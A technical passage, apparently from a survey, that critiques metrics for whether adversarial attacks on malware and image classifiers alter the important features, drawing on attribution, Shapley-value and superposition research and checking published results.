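The earlier pixel contributed −0.20 to the true label 9, +0.25 to 8 and −0.05 to 3. If it is the only change, the untargeted PSPP is 0.56. If the attacker is aiming at 8, the targeted PSPP is 1 and the targeted PSPE is 0. These values are reversed if the attacker is aiming at 3. With two labels, the targeted and untargeted formulas give the same results.

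The targeted version doesn't average over wrong labels, but it leaves out the true label. Suppose a change contributes +0.10 to the target 8 and +0.30 to the true label 9. It counts as correctly directed, even though it favors the 9 over the 8 by 0.20. Counting a change as correct only when it contributes more to the target than to the true label would avoid this error.

### Signs without sizes

All four measures use only the sign of each attribution. Suppose an attack on a malware detector makes ten changes, nine with an attribution of −0.01 for "malware" and one with +0.5. The attributions add up to +0.41, so together the changed features strongly support the true label. Yet the PSPP is 0.9 and the PSPE is 0.1, values that suggest an excellent attack. If the signs were reversed, the PSPP would be 0.1 even though the changed features together opposed "malware" by 0.41.

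An analyst could weight each change by the size of its attribution, which would make the correctly directed share in the original example 0.09/0.59, or 15%. However, counting signs prevents a single extreme attribution from dominating the result. Counting signs suits images, where an attack spreads its effect over hundreds of similar pixels, better than tables in which two or three columns decide most predictions.

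The count also depends on how a property is encoded as features. If a table stores marital status as one yes/no column per category, changing "married" to "single" alters two columns and counts as two changes, while changing age counts as one. Two equally useful edits to a loan application can therefore have different weights in the PSPP only because of the encoding.

### Features that the attack leaves alone

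In information retrieval, precision is the share of retrieved items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that a search retrieves. PSPP is a type of precision because it divides by the number of changes, so an important feature that the attacker never changes does not lower the score.

Suppose a file has 50 features that support the label "malware". One attack changes 3 of them and turns all 3 against the label, so its PSPP is 1. Another changes 40 and turns 30 against the label, so its PSPP is 0.75. Recall over the 50 features would be 6% for the first attack and 60% for the second.

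This matters most when an attack fails. If the detector still recognizes the file after 3 correctly directed changes, the PSPP doesn't explain why, but the low recall shows that there were 47 other features to try. Low recall is not a flaw in a successful attack, because the attacker only has to change enough features to cross the threshold.

### Before and after the attack

There are two different ways to ask whether an attack hit the features that matter:

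- Did the attacker choose features that supported the original prediction? The answer comes from an explanation of x, before the attack.
- Do the changed features oppose the true label now? The answer comes from an explanation of x′, after the attack.

PSPP, PSPE, HCR and APE all concern the state after the attack. The results can differ for the same change, as in this hypothetical example with ten changes and two labels.

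| | Opposes the true label afterwards | Supports the true label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Supported the true label before | 4 | 3 |
| Opposed the true label before | 2 | 1 |

Of the 10 features the attacker changed, 7 supported the true label beforehand. Afterwards, 6 of the 10 oppose it, so the PSPP is 0.6. But 2 of those 6 already opposed the true label, and the PSPP still counts them as successes. Another 3 features count as errors because they still support the true label, even though the attacker was right to target them.

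When Amich and Eshete restricted their attacks to features that had supported the true label, they took the signs from an explanation of the original input and scored the results with explanations of the attacked one. Their follow-up, *EG-Booster* (Amich and Eshete, 2021), presents an attack tool that uses the signs from before the attack. They call a feature "positive" if it supports the true label of the original image and "negative" if it opposes it. The tool adds changes to positive features, which they call "consequential", and removes changes to negative features, which they call "non-consequential". A consequential change is thus one predicted to help the attack, and it can still count as misdirected under an explanation of the attacked image.

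For some attacks, an explanation computed beforehand cannot separate correctly directed changes from misdirected ones. Suppose every feature is binary and the reference input is all zeros. A feature that is absent from the file already has its reference value, so switching it off changes nothing and its Shapley value is zero. An additive attack can change only absent features, so all its changes would go to neutral features. An analyst would need a different reference to rank these features in advance.

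### Overlap with an important region

Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021), in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, measured how well attacks on ImageNet photographs targeted the pixels important to a network's decision. They counted a pixel as changed if the area around it differed visibly from the original according to SSIM, an index that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches. To find the important pixels, they applied GradCAM++ to the original images, producing heat maps of the areas that contributed to the network's decision. They kept the areas with a value above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

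Let C be the set of changed pixels and G the important region. Their main scores for one image, which they average over all images, are:

precision = |C ∩ G| / |C|

recall = |C ∩ G| / |G|

IOU outside = |C \ G| / |C ∪ (not G)|

The vertical bars stand for the number of pixels in a set, and C \ G is the set of changed pixels outside the important region. "IOU" means intersection over union, a common measure of how much two areas overlap. A low value is good for IOU outside, because it means few changes fell outside the region.

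| Attack | Share of pixels changed | Precision | Recall | IOU outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 98% | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Projected gradient descent | 32% | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| FPGAP | 5% | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Pochimireddy and colleagues designed the FPGAP attack to keep the SSIM high. All the attacks in the table fooled the network on nearly every image. The fast gradient sign method has almost perfect recall because it changes almost every pixel, so the researchers doubt that recall is a relevant measure here.

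Recall is more informative when compared with the share of all pixels changed. The two would be about equal if an attack changed pixels at random, and they are about equal for the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent changed 32% of all pixels but only 25% of the important ones, so by this measure it did slightly worse than chance. FPGAP changed 4.5% of all pixels and 8.4% of the important ones, nearly twice as many important pixels as expected by chance. These comparisons are approximate because they use ratios of averages.

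IOU outside also has a weakness, because an attack that changes few pixels can score well even if it misses the important region completely. If the region covers 16% of an image and an attack changes 1% of the pixels, all outside the region, the score is 0.01/0.84, or about 0.01, which is better than FPGAP's 0.04. The precision would be zero, so precision and IOU outside should be read together.

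Like PSPP, these scores weight every counted pixel equally, but they do not account for the direction of a change. A change inside the important region counts as a hit whether it weakens or strengthens the evidence for the true label.

### Later counts after the attack

More recent work has counted how many of the changed features rank highly in the explanation of the attacked input. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, study classifiers that hide most of an input's features at random, label what is left, repeat this many times and take a majority vote. Their attribution for a feature is

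αᵢ = (1/d) · (share of votes for the predicted label among the samples in which feature i is visible)

where d is the number of features. These attributions add up to the predicted label's share of all votes. They can't be negative, so the method has no equivalent of a misdirected change.

For a text that an attacker has altered, let L be the set of altered words and E the set of the e words with the highest attributions for the predicted label. Wang and Jia define:

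top-e precision = |E ∩ L| / e

top-e recall = |E ∩ L| / |L|

Suppose an attacker alters 4 words, and 3 of them are among the 5 words with the highest attributions. The precision is 3/5 and the recall is 3/4. Despite the names, recall is more similar to PSPP than precision is, because recall and PSPP both divide by the number of changes. Recall also depends on e, the number of top-attributed words considered. If the attacker alters 20 words and e is 5, the recall can't exceed 0.25.

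Wang and Jia also derive a guarantee for attacks that change up to T features. Their certified detection size, r, is the largest number for which they can prove that at least r changed features will be among the top e in any attack that changes the label. The certified detection rate is r/T. The proof relies on each changed feature affecting only the votes in which it is visible. To change the majority, the attacker must change many of those votes, which tends to raise the changed features' attributions for the new label. If T is 4 and r is 2, the rate is 50%, and a successful attack that changes four features can keep at most two of them out of the top e. The rate describes a classifier and its explanations under the worst possible attack, so it can't show whether one actual attack was better than another.

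*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a similar test for a neural network that detects intrusions in computer networks. The test attacks this model with the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, then uses Top-1, Top-3 and mean attribution rank to score how well explanations locate the changed features. Top-1 and Top-3 usually measure whether a changed feature ranks first or among the first three, so any explanation would pass if an attack changed every feature.

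The measures have much in common once we write them as fractions.

| Measure | Input explained | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPP, with two labels | attacked | changed features that oppose the true label | all changed features |
| PSPE | attacked | changed features that support the true label | all changed features |
| Precision of Pochimireddy and colleagues | original | changed pixels in the important region | all changed pixels |
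| Recall of Pochimireddy and colleagues | original | changed pixels in the important region | all pixels in the region |
| Top-e precision of Wang and Jia | attacked | changed words among the top e | e |
| Top-e recall of Wang and Jia | attacked | changed words among the top e | all changed words |

Only PSPP and PSPE separate changes by direction. The measures also differ in purpose. Wang and Jia assume that the altered words caused the error, so a low recall is evidence against the explanation. Amich and Eshete assume that the explanation is accurate, so a low PSPP is evidence against the attack. But either an inaccurate explanation or a poorly directed attack could produce a small overlap between changed features and important ones, so an analyst needs independent evidence that the explanations are accurate before blaming the attack.

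Researchers working with tabular data have mostly continued to count changes without checking whether they influenced the prediction. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) reports how often each attack changed each column in three datasets with both numerical and categorical columns. These counts show which columns an attack changes most often, but a column that the classifier doesn't use could still have a high count. He et al. intend their sensitivity score to respond to changes in important features, but its calculation doesn't take the classifier into account either.

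For their SHAP check, Itzhakev and colleagues report the share of attacked rows in which at least one feature has an unusual attribution, and the average number of such features per row. Lower values on either measure mean a stealthier attack. An attack could score badly on these measures and well on PSPP, for example if it turned one column so strongly against the true label that that column's attribution became abnormal.

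### Changes that an attack could do without

Another way to find wasted changes is to undo them and check whether the attack still works. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) formalizes this idea. It defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, where minimal means that no smaller part of the set would be enough. The paper proves that if a successful attack changes an irrelevant feature, another attack can succeed by changing only some of the same features and leaving that one alone. A minimal attack, from which no change can be removed, therefore changes only relevant features, and every relevant feature appears in some minimal attack.

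*Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022), a paper on explanations with mathematical guarantees, applies a similar idea to the closest adversarial example. It calls every feature that this example changes "essential". If the region under study contains no other adversarial example, every change is necessary, because undoing an unnecessary one would produce a second adversarial example in the region. The paper proves that its attribution method, EVA, gives essential features a score above zero and all other features a score of exactly zero.

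Attack B shows how these ideas differ from counting signs. On the files where it evaded the detector, any 12 of its 25 helpful changes would have been enough, but 11 would not. If each feature can only keep its original value or take the attacker's, all 25 helpful features are relevant, since each belongs to some successful set of 12, and the other 15 are irrelevant. This agrees with a PSPP of 0.625. But a minimal attack makes only 12 changes, so 13 of the correctly directed ones were unnecessary too. PSPP and PSPE don't measure this redundancy, because a redundant change has the same sign as a necessary one.

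An analyst can find a minimal attack without an explanation method by undoing the changes one at a time, querying the classifier after each step, and restoring any change whose removal makes the attack fail. If the classifier has interactions between features, one pass may not be enough, and undoing the changes in a different order can lead to a different minimal attack. The number of queries grows with the number of changes, but 40 extra queries are few compared with the hundreds or thousands that LIME and SHAP may need per explanation.

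*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* also concludes that the ranking of features by Shapley value is unrelated to whether those features can keep or change a prediction. This result shows that the two can disagree in principle, but it doesn't establish how often they do for real classifiers. A feature's Shapley value, high or low, therefore doesn't prove whether an attack needed to change that feature.

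## The contribution of a feature and the contribution of a change

An attribution estimates how much a feature's current value contributes to the prediction. PSPP and PSPE use attributions to assess whether changing a feature helped the attacker, but that also depends on the feature's original value. The attribution and the effect of the change can have opposite signs even when the classifier is linear and the explanation is exact.

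### A linear counterexample

The counterexample follows from the definition of an attribution and doesn't come from Amich and Eshete. Suppose a classifier adds 2x to its score for the true label, where x is a feature with reference value 0. An attacker lowers x from 3 to 2, which lowers the true label's score by 2, as the attacker wants. But the feature's attribution after the attack is 2 · (2 − 0) = +4, which is positive, so the change counts as misdirected.

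The opposite error occurs just as easily. If the attacker raises the same feature from −3 to −2, the true label's score rises by 2 points, which works against the attack. But the feature's attribution after the change is −4, so the change counts as correctly directed.

For a feature with weight w, original value x, attacked value x′ and reference value r, a linear model gives

w(x′ − r) = w(x − r) + w(x′ − x)

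The left side is the attribution after the attack. On the right, the first term is the attribution before the attack and the second is the effect of the change. If the change is small compared with the feature's distance from the reference, the left side has the same sign as the first term. The count is wrong whenever an attack moves a feature towards its reference value without passing it. The first three rows of this table show this for a weight of 2 and a reference of 0.

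| Original value | Attacked value | Effect on the true label's score | Attribution afterwards | The change counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | −2 | +4 | misdirected |
| −3 | −2 | +2 | −4 | correctly directed |
| 3 | 0 | −6 | 0 | neutral |
| 3 | −1 | −8 | −2 | correctly directed |
| 3 | 4 | +2 | +8 | misdirected |

Attacks on images often make small changes to pixels that are far from the reference. For example, when the fast gradient sign method attacks a linear model with two labels, every change helps the attacker. Suppose that the reference is black, that no pixel ends up black, and that half of the weights favor the true label. The attack slightly darkens the pixels with those weights, but their attributions stay positive. It brightens the other half, whose attributions stay negative. The PSPE is 50% and the PSPP is 0.5, the same scores that an attack would get if it moved every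 pixel in the opposite direction.

Amich and Eshete's own attack on digit images is less prone to this error because it adds noise to the background, which starts out black or nearly black. They describe SHAP as switching features off by setting them to zero, which is black in these images. Brightening a pixel then moves it away from its reference value, so its attribution has the same sign as the effect of the change. But if the software fills in absent pixels from ordinary digit images, a pixel's average brightness might be 0.3. Raising that pixel from 0 to 0.2 leaves it below the average, so its attribution has the wrong sign.

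### Yes/no features

For a yes/no feature that an attack switches from 0 to 1, the original value is also the usual reference value. The attribution before the attack is zero, so the attribution afterwards and the effect of the change are both w · (1 − 0) = w. In CuckooTrace, one of Amich and Eshete's two malware datasets, all 1,549 features are yes/no and the attack only switches them on, so the linear counterexample can't arise as long as the reference is all zeros. If an attack could also switch features off, their attribution afterwards would be zero, and each of those changes would count as neutral whatever its effect.

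Attribution is a less reliable guide to the effect of a change when the features are counts or sizes, even if the attack only adds to them. The earlier detector added 0.01 to its malware score per text string. If an attacker pads a file from 30 strings to 40, the score rises by 0.10, which hurts the attack. But measured against an average file with 50 strings, the attribution is −0.10, so the change counts as correctly directed.

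Interactions between features can also cause errors in a yes/no table. Suppose a detector gives a bare file a malware probability of 0.10, a file with compressed code 0.70, a file with an installer library 0.60, and a file with both 0.40, because the combination is typical of legitimate installers. An attacker adds the library to a malicious file that contains compressed code. This helps the attacker, because the probability falls from 0.70 to 0.40. But the library's Shapley value also includes its effect in a file without compressed code, where it raises the probability by 0.50. The Shapley value is the average of +0.50 and −0.30, which is +0.10, so the change counts as misdirected.

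The problem is thus smaller for tables of yes/no features than for pixels, but it disappears completely only if the model is linear.

### Crediting the change itself

We can avoid the mismatch by measuring what each change does. Let z(S) be the attacker's gain when only the changes in the set S are in place, for example how far the true label's score has fallen from its original value. There are several ways to divide the gain among the changes:

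- Undo one change, keep all the others, and re-run the model. The credit is z(all) − z(all except i).
- Apply one change alone to the original input. The credit is z(i alone).
- Average the gain from each change over all possible orders. This is the Shapley value, with the changes as the players and the original input as the reference.

The last method doesn't require an input that stands for "no information". In a linear model, all these methods agree. They assign a credit of +2 to lowering the feature from 3 to 2, because that change lowers the true label's score by 2 points.

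The contribution of a feature and the contribution of a change differ when changes interact. Suppose an attack makes two changes that are together worth 1 point. The table shows the credit each change receives.

| | Undo one | Apply one alone | Average over orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The changes work only together | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Either change is enough | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Undoing one change makes both look useless when either is enough, although undoing both would cancel the attack. Applying one alone makes both look useless when the attack needs the pair. The Shapley value gives sensible credit in each case, but it can't tell the cases apart. A separate measure of interaction can:

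interaction = z(both) − z(first alone) − z(second alone) + z(neither)

This is +1 if the changes work only together and −1 if either is enough. An analyst can often get the same information by comparing the first two columns. If a change gets high credit when undone but none when applied alone, it depends on other changes.

The gain should be measured by the score, not the label. The earlier attack B evades the detector with a file score of −0.20, and undoing one helpful change raises the score only to −0.12. The label stays the same, so a test based on labels would assign zero contribution to all 25 helpful changes.

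Estimating Shapley values for 40 changes from 100 random orders takes about 4,000 queries, roughly 100 times as many as undoing each change once. All these methods also create inputs that nobody submitted. If an attack on a medical table alters a patient's weight and body mass index together, undoing only one of those changes produces a record that no real patient could have, and the classifier's output for it may be hard to interpret.

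### Undoing changes to image regions

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, undid changes to photographs from ImageNet. Their attacks were targeted, and they divided each image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels to save computing time. For each square they restored the original pixels, re-ran the network, and recorded two numbers:

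- d₀ is how much the score for the true label rises when the changes in the square are gone.
- d_t is how much the score for the target label falls.

The sum of the two is the square's sensitivity, and the promotion-suppression ratio is

r = log₂(d_t / d₀)

If restoring a square raises the true label's score by 0.2 and lowers the target's by 0.8, the ratio is log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2. Xu and colleagues call changes with a ratio above 1 promotion-dominated, because they mainly boost the target, those with a ratio below −1 suppression-dominated, and those in between balanced.

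They examined 5,000 images with four attacks and two networks. Squares with larger changes tended to have higher sensitivity, but the relationship was weaker for an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, which alters every pixel. Changes that suppressed the true label tended to fall in areas that had supported that label, and changes that promoted the target label in areas that supported the target after the attack. Where these areas overlapped, balanced changes did both.

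Xu and colleagues replace any negative d₀ or d_t with a small positive constant, so their study can't show what share of changes was misdirected. If both values are negative for a square, meaning its changes worked against the attacker in both respects, the square gets a ratio of exactly 0 and counts as balanced. Its sensitivity is tiny, though, so it would rarely appear in their pictures, which show only the most sensitive squares.

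They also tested whether an attack needs its least sensitive squares. They ranked the squares by sensitivity, dropped the lowest ones that together made up less than 30% of the total, and reran the attack on the remaining pixels. These are the results for the network ResNet-v2-101.

| Attack | Values changed at first | Values changed when restricted | Success rate when restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
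| Iterative fast gradient sign method | 266,031 | 61,055 | 96.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 268,117 | 21,103 | 100% |
| EAD, which favors sparse changes | 66,584 | 20,147 | 100% |
| StrAttack, which favors changes in groups | 30,823 | 18,744 | 100% |

The Carlini and Wagner attack could still succeed with 92% fewer changes, while the Euclidean size of its alteration grew only from 0.697 to 0.727. Xu and colleagues conclude that many changes are redundant. An attack can do without them, but the restricted attack chose new values for the remaining pixels. For the iterative fast gradient sign method, the largest single change roughly doubled, from 0.017 to 0.035. The removed changes may therefore have contributed to the original attack, and the new values may have made up for their loss.

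### Shapley values of changed pixels

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, treated the changes themselves as the players. For a targeted attack, their gain is

z(S) = score for the target − score for the true label

with only the changes in S applied to the original image. This gain takes account of the true label, which the targeted version of PSPP leaves out.

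Wang and colleagues grouped the pixels into 4-by-4 blocks to make the calculation feasible. They split each change into many small equal steps and used gradients to estimate the gain from each step. They then merged neighboring blocks that interacted strongly into larger components, and compared these components in ordinary networks and networks trained on attacked images. The experiments used three sizes of ResNet and two image collections, one of birds and one of everyday objects.

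In all six comparisons, adversarially trained networks had a larger share of components that lay mainly on the object rather than the background (79% to 90%, against 56% to 69% for ordinary networks). They also had a larger share that mainly lowered the true label's score (48% to 83%, against 32% to 63%). Wang and colleagues measured the second share by undoing one component at a time and comparing the sizes of the two effects, ignoring their signs. A component that strongly raised the true label's score would therefore also count as mainly lowering it.

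On everyday objects, more than half of the components in ordinary networks mainly raised the target's score. This matters for PSPE, which considers only the true label. A change that only raises the target's score has no effect on the true label's raw score. But if the classifier converts scores to probabilities that sum to one, the same change lowers the true label's probability. The change can therefore be neutral or correctly directed, depending on whether the analyst explains the raw score or the probability.

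The study's measure of interaction has a flaw. For a set of changes S, the formula is

I[S] = φ′_S − Σ φᵢ

where φᵢ is the ordinary Shapley value of change i, the sum runs over the changes in S, and φ′_S is the value of S when its members enter as a single player. Wang and colleagues interpret a positive result as cooperation and a negative one as conflict. But if an attack makes only two changes and S contains both, φ′_S is the whole gain, and so is the sum of the separate Shapley values. The interaction is zero whether the changes work only together or either one is enough.

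In larger attacks, the interaction can even have the wrong sign. If an attack gains 1 point only when all three of its changes are present, each change has a Shapley value of ⅓. Merging two of them leaves two players with ½ each, so the interaction is ½ − ⅔ = −⅙. The formula indicates conflict between changes that need each other. Calculating each φᵢ with the rest of S absent would be closer to the paper's own description, which refers to the importance of each pixel working individually. Until someone repeats the analysis that way, the components are weak evidence about which changes cooperate.

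In another experiment, Wang and colleagues divided images into 64 regions and used Shapley values to measure how much the smallest successful alteration shrinks when the attacker may change a given region. They compared an attack that limits Euclidean distance with one that limits the largest change to any pixel. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap between the two attacks' regional values was 0.68 to 0.76, but the overlap between the sizes of their changes was only 0.47 to 0.67. In one portrait, the second attack spread its changes evenly over the photograph, but the regions that mattered were mostly on the face. These averages come from only 10 images each, but they suggest that the size of a change can be a poor guide to its importance.

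*A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) provides separate evidence that pixels work in groups. It measures interactions between the pixels of an image before and after projected gradient descent. In both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the attack mostly weakened high-order interactions, where the interaction between two pixels depends on many other pixels being present. Applying one change alone would miss most of this effect.

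### Whether a pixel is the right unit

Crediting changes correctly still leaves open whether a single pixel is a meaningful thing to credit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, used "feature" for any function that turns a whole input into a number, such as how furry an animal in a photograph looks. For two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they scale each feature f to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and then define:

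- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to point to the right label.
- It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted alteration to every input.
- It is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition and fails the second.

A faint texture might cover 1,000 pixels of most cat photographs and shift each pixel by 0.005. A detector that adds up these shifts would get 5, enough to recognize a cat. An attacker who moves each pixel by 0.01 in the opposite direction would change the total to −5, and no person would notice either pattern.

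Ilyas and colleagues tested whether ordinary classifiers rely on such features. They altered each training image slightly so that a standard network gave it a different label, then relabeled the image with that wrong label. To a person, the new training set looked completely mislabeled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. A new network trained on this set still achieved good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labeled images. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify real images.

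They didn't claim that this explains every adversarial example, and they cite another researcher's attacks that don't use non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. If they were as useful as natural image features, a network should also be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

If an attack adds or reverses a pattern, each altered pixel is a small part of one larger change. If the pattern is a simple sum, like the cat texture, we can still divide the effect among the pixels. Each pixel gets a thousandth of the credit, and counting signs gives the right answer if the credit is for the change to the pixel, not for the pixel itself. If the pattern depends on combinations of pixels, the division is partly arbitrary, and a well-designed attack could include many pixel changes that don't help individually.

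Xu and colleagues attacked images in which people had marked colors, materials, parts and objects, and identified the units inside the network whose active areas changed most. In most cases, these units matched the marked concepts better than random units in the same layer did. When an attack changed the prediction from airliner to seashore, units that responded to airplanes weakened and units that responded to beaches strengthened. Switching off ten sensitive, concept-related units raised accuracy under a 10-step attack from 42% to 60% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 78% to 76%. Switching off ten random units had almost no effect on accuracy under attack. The researchers call these results preliminary.

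### Interference between internal features

More recent research examines how internal features overlap. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction in the space of its internal values, even though these directions can't all be perpendicular. This is called superposition. When one feature becomes active, it also slightly activates the features whose directions overlap with its own. If a₁, a₂, … are the features' strengths and v₁, v₂, … their directions, each of length one, the network's reading of feature j is

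aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The sum over all other features is the interference. It is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 shifts the reading of feature j by 0.5.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues studied this in small networks in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), using inputs whose true labels they could calculate. Each input contained evidence for every class, and its true label was the class with the most evidence. A simplified case has four classes but only two internal dimensions. Let a, b, c and d be the evidence for classes A to D, and suppose the network represents A and C as opposite directions along one dimension, and B and D as opposite directions along the other. Its scores are then a − c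 for A, b − d for B, c − a for C and d − b for D.

| | a | b | c | d | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Attacked input | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The attacked input still has the most evidence for A, but the network labels it B. All four of the attacker's changes are necessary for this error, because each closes 0.03 of the original gap of 0.10 and three would close only 0.09. That includes the changes to the evidence for C and D, even though C and D seem to have nothing to do with the error.

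Attributions after the attack are very different. Against a reference of zero, a supports A, c opposes it, and b and d are neutral. The PSPE and PSPP are both 0.25, although the attack contains no wasted changes. If we instead credit each change with its effect on the gap between B and A, all four changes get the same positive value.

Stevinson and colleagues proved that, in networks of this type, the most efficient alteration changes each input feature in proportion to how far its internal direction points from the original class to the target. Projected gradient descent found nearly the same alterations, with a cosine similarity to the theoretical optimum of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Any alteration that changed the network's label also changed the true label.

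Results on real image classifiers were more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer, a common image network, and tested whether overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the other classes. They left out the original and target classes, whose scores an attack moves by design. When the layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but accuracy on unaltered images was only 59%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89% and the correlation was 0.16. Strong weight decay, a standard training technique that keeps weights small, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples to exist.

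Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, consider superposition a possible primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. In small networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) reduced both. Their evidence for ResNet18, a larger image network, was only indirect. Sparse autoencoders, which try to represent a network's internal values using a few active features for each input, reproduced those values more accurately in adversarially trained networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but they could not change superposition directly and observe the effect on robustness.

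Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the experiment with mislabeled training images. The alterations might activate combinations of useful internal features that interfere with one another, so a new network could learn something useful from them. On this view, a non-robust pattern in the pixels is a by-product of how the network stores its features.

An analyst could therefore measure how an attack moves each internal feature instead of scoring thousands of pixels. This is easiest in a network's last layer, where the weights give the direction for each class. In earlier layers, the analyst would first have to find the features with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder, whose errors would affect the scores. This step is less necessary for malware tables with named columns, because an attacker who adds a library to a program changes a feature that already has a meaning.

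## What the counts found for malware and digit classifiers

Amich and Eshete tested their measures on seven malware detectors and one digit classifier. The HCR averaged 55% and the APE averaged 36%, but the results varied widely between datasets. Two of the eight HCRs were higher than the formula allows.

### Datasets, classifiers and attacks

For the CuckooTrace dataset, Amich and Eshete collected 40,000 Windows programs, half of them malware from the VirusShare repository and half harmless programs from a freeware site. They ran each one in Cuckoo, a sandbox that isolates a program and logs its behavior. The dataset has 1,549 yes/no features, of which 80 represent calls to system functions, 559 represent system files and 910 represent code libraries that the program loads. Amich and Eshete used 24,000 programs to train the classifiers, 10,000 for the explanation method and 6,000 for the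 attacks.

EMBER is a public benchmark of features extracted from 1 million Windows programs without running them. These include header information, the frequency of each byte value, statistics on text strings, and the functions that a file imports or exports. MNIST is the standard collection of handwritten digits.

| | CuckooTrace | EMBER | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1,549, all yes/no | 2,351, many of them numerical | 784 pixels, from 0 to 1 |
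| Labels | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Inputs set aside for attacks or testing | 6,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Attack | switches features on | raises feature values | adds noise to the background |
| Explanation method | LIME | LIME | SHAP |

The attacker knows which features the classifier uses but nothing about its inner workings. For malware, the attack changes one feature after another until the classifier labels the file harmless. It only makes additions, and on EMBER it also keeps each value within its permitted range. For digits, it adds random noise to the background and leaves the white strokes unchanged. Amich and Eshete chose these attacks because they were quick to run and fooled the classifiers. They don't specify the order in which the malware attack changes features, how many changes it made per file, or when it stopped if it hadn't succeeded.

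The paper used LIME for the malware detectors because two comparative studies had found it worked best on security systems. It used Deep Explainer, a version of SHAP designed for neural networks, for the digit classifiers.

### Results for the eight classifiers

The multilayer perceptron, the deep neural network and the convolutional network are all neural networks with several layers. Logistic regression is a linear model. A decision tree classifies a file by applying a series of tests to its features. Random forests and extra trees combine many such trees, and LightGBM builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

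| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | HCR | APE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace | Multilayer perceptron | 96% | 6.05% | 34.56% | 32.96% |
| CuckooTrace | Logistic regression | 95% | 21.75% | 34.96% | 38.92% |
| CuckooTrace | Random forest | 96% | 18.61% | 36.09% | 60.73% |
| CuckooTrace | Decision tree | 96% | 7.8% | 66.85% | 37.86% |
| CuckooTrace | Extra trees | 96% | 16.27% | 33.41% | 54.62% |
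| EMBER | LightGBM | 97.3% | 56.06% | 95.03% | 7.47% |
| EMBER | Deep neural network | 93% | 12.08% | 96.72% | 4.89% |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 99.4% | 33.1% | 44.31% | 49.40% |

The averages describe none of these classifiers well. Even the digit classifier, whose HCR is closest to the 55% average, is 11 points away from it. EMBER accounts for much of the gap between average HCR and average APE, because its own averages are 96% and 6%. Without its two classifiers, the overall average HCR would be 42% and the average APE 46%.

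Amich and Eshete also plotted the PSPP of every attacked CuckooTrace file. For almost all of the five classifiers, many files evaded detection with a PSPP below the 0.5 threshold. Some files with a PSPP above 0.5 failed to evade detection, especially for logistic regression and the three tree-based classifiers.

They suggest that these failures may occur because a few misdirected changes are enough to spoil an attack, or because the explanations of the classifier's predictions are inaccurate or unstable. A simpler possibility is that some files start so far from the threshold that they remain on the malware side even if every change helps. PSPP wouldn't show this because it doesn't measure how far the score moved or how far it had to go.

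Sampling error is a minor concern. If half of the 6,000 CuckooTrace files set aside were malware, each percentage is based on about 3,000 attacked files and has a standard error of about one percentage point. The larger doubts are about how Amich and Eshete calculated the figures and what to compare them with.

### HCRs above the evasion rate

LightGBM's HCR is higher than its evasion rate, which is impossible under the formula. The deep neural network has the same problem, with an HCR of 96.72% and an evasion rate of 87.92%. Amich and Eshete gave the same figures in their preprint and didn't correct or explain them in the published version.

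The accuracies might also include unattacked harmless files, which would make the evasion rate among attacked files higher than the accuracies suggest. The deep neural network's result rules this out if half of the files were harmless. The network labeled 93% of files correctly before the attack, so even if all its errors were on harmless files, correctly labeled harmless files would make up 43% of the total. Accuracy would then have stayed at or above 43% after the attack, but it fell to 12.08%.

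The two mistakes suggested earlier, dividing by the number of evading files or counting files that didn't evade, are still plausible. We can work out what the HCR should have been in each case.

| Classifier | Reported HCR | Correct HCR if they divided by evading files | Correct HCR if they also counted files that didn't evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 95.03% | 41.8% | 39.0% to 43.9% |
| Deep neural network | 96.72% | 85.0% | 84.6% to 87.9% |

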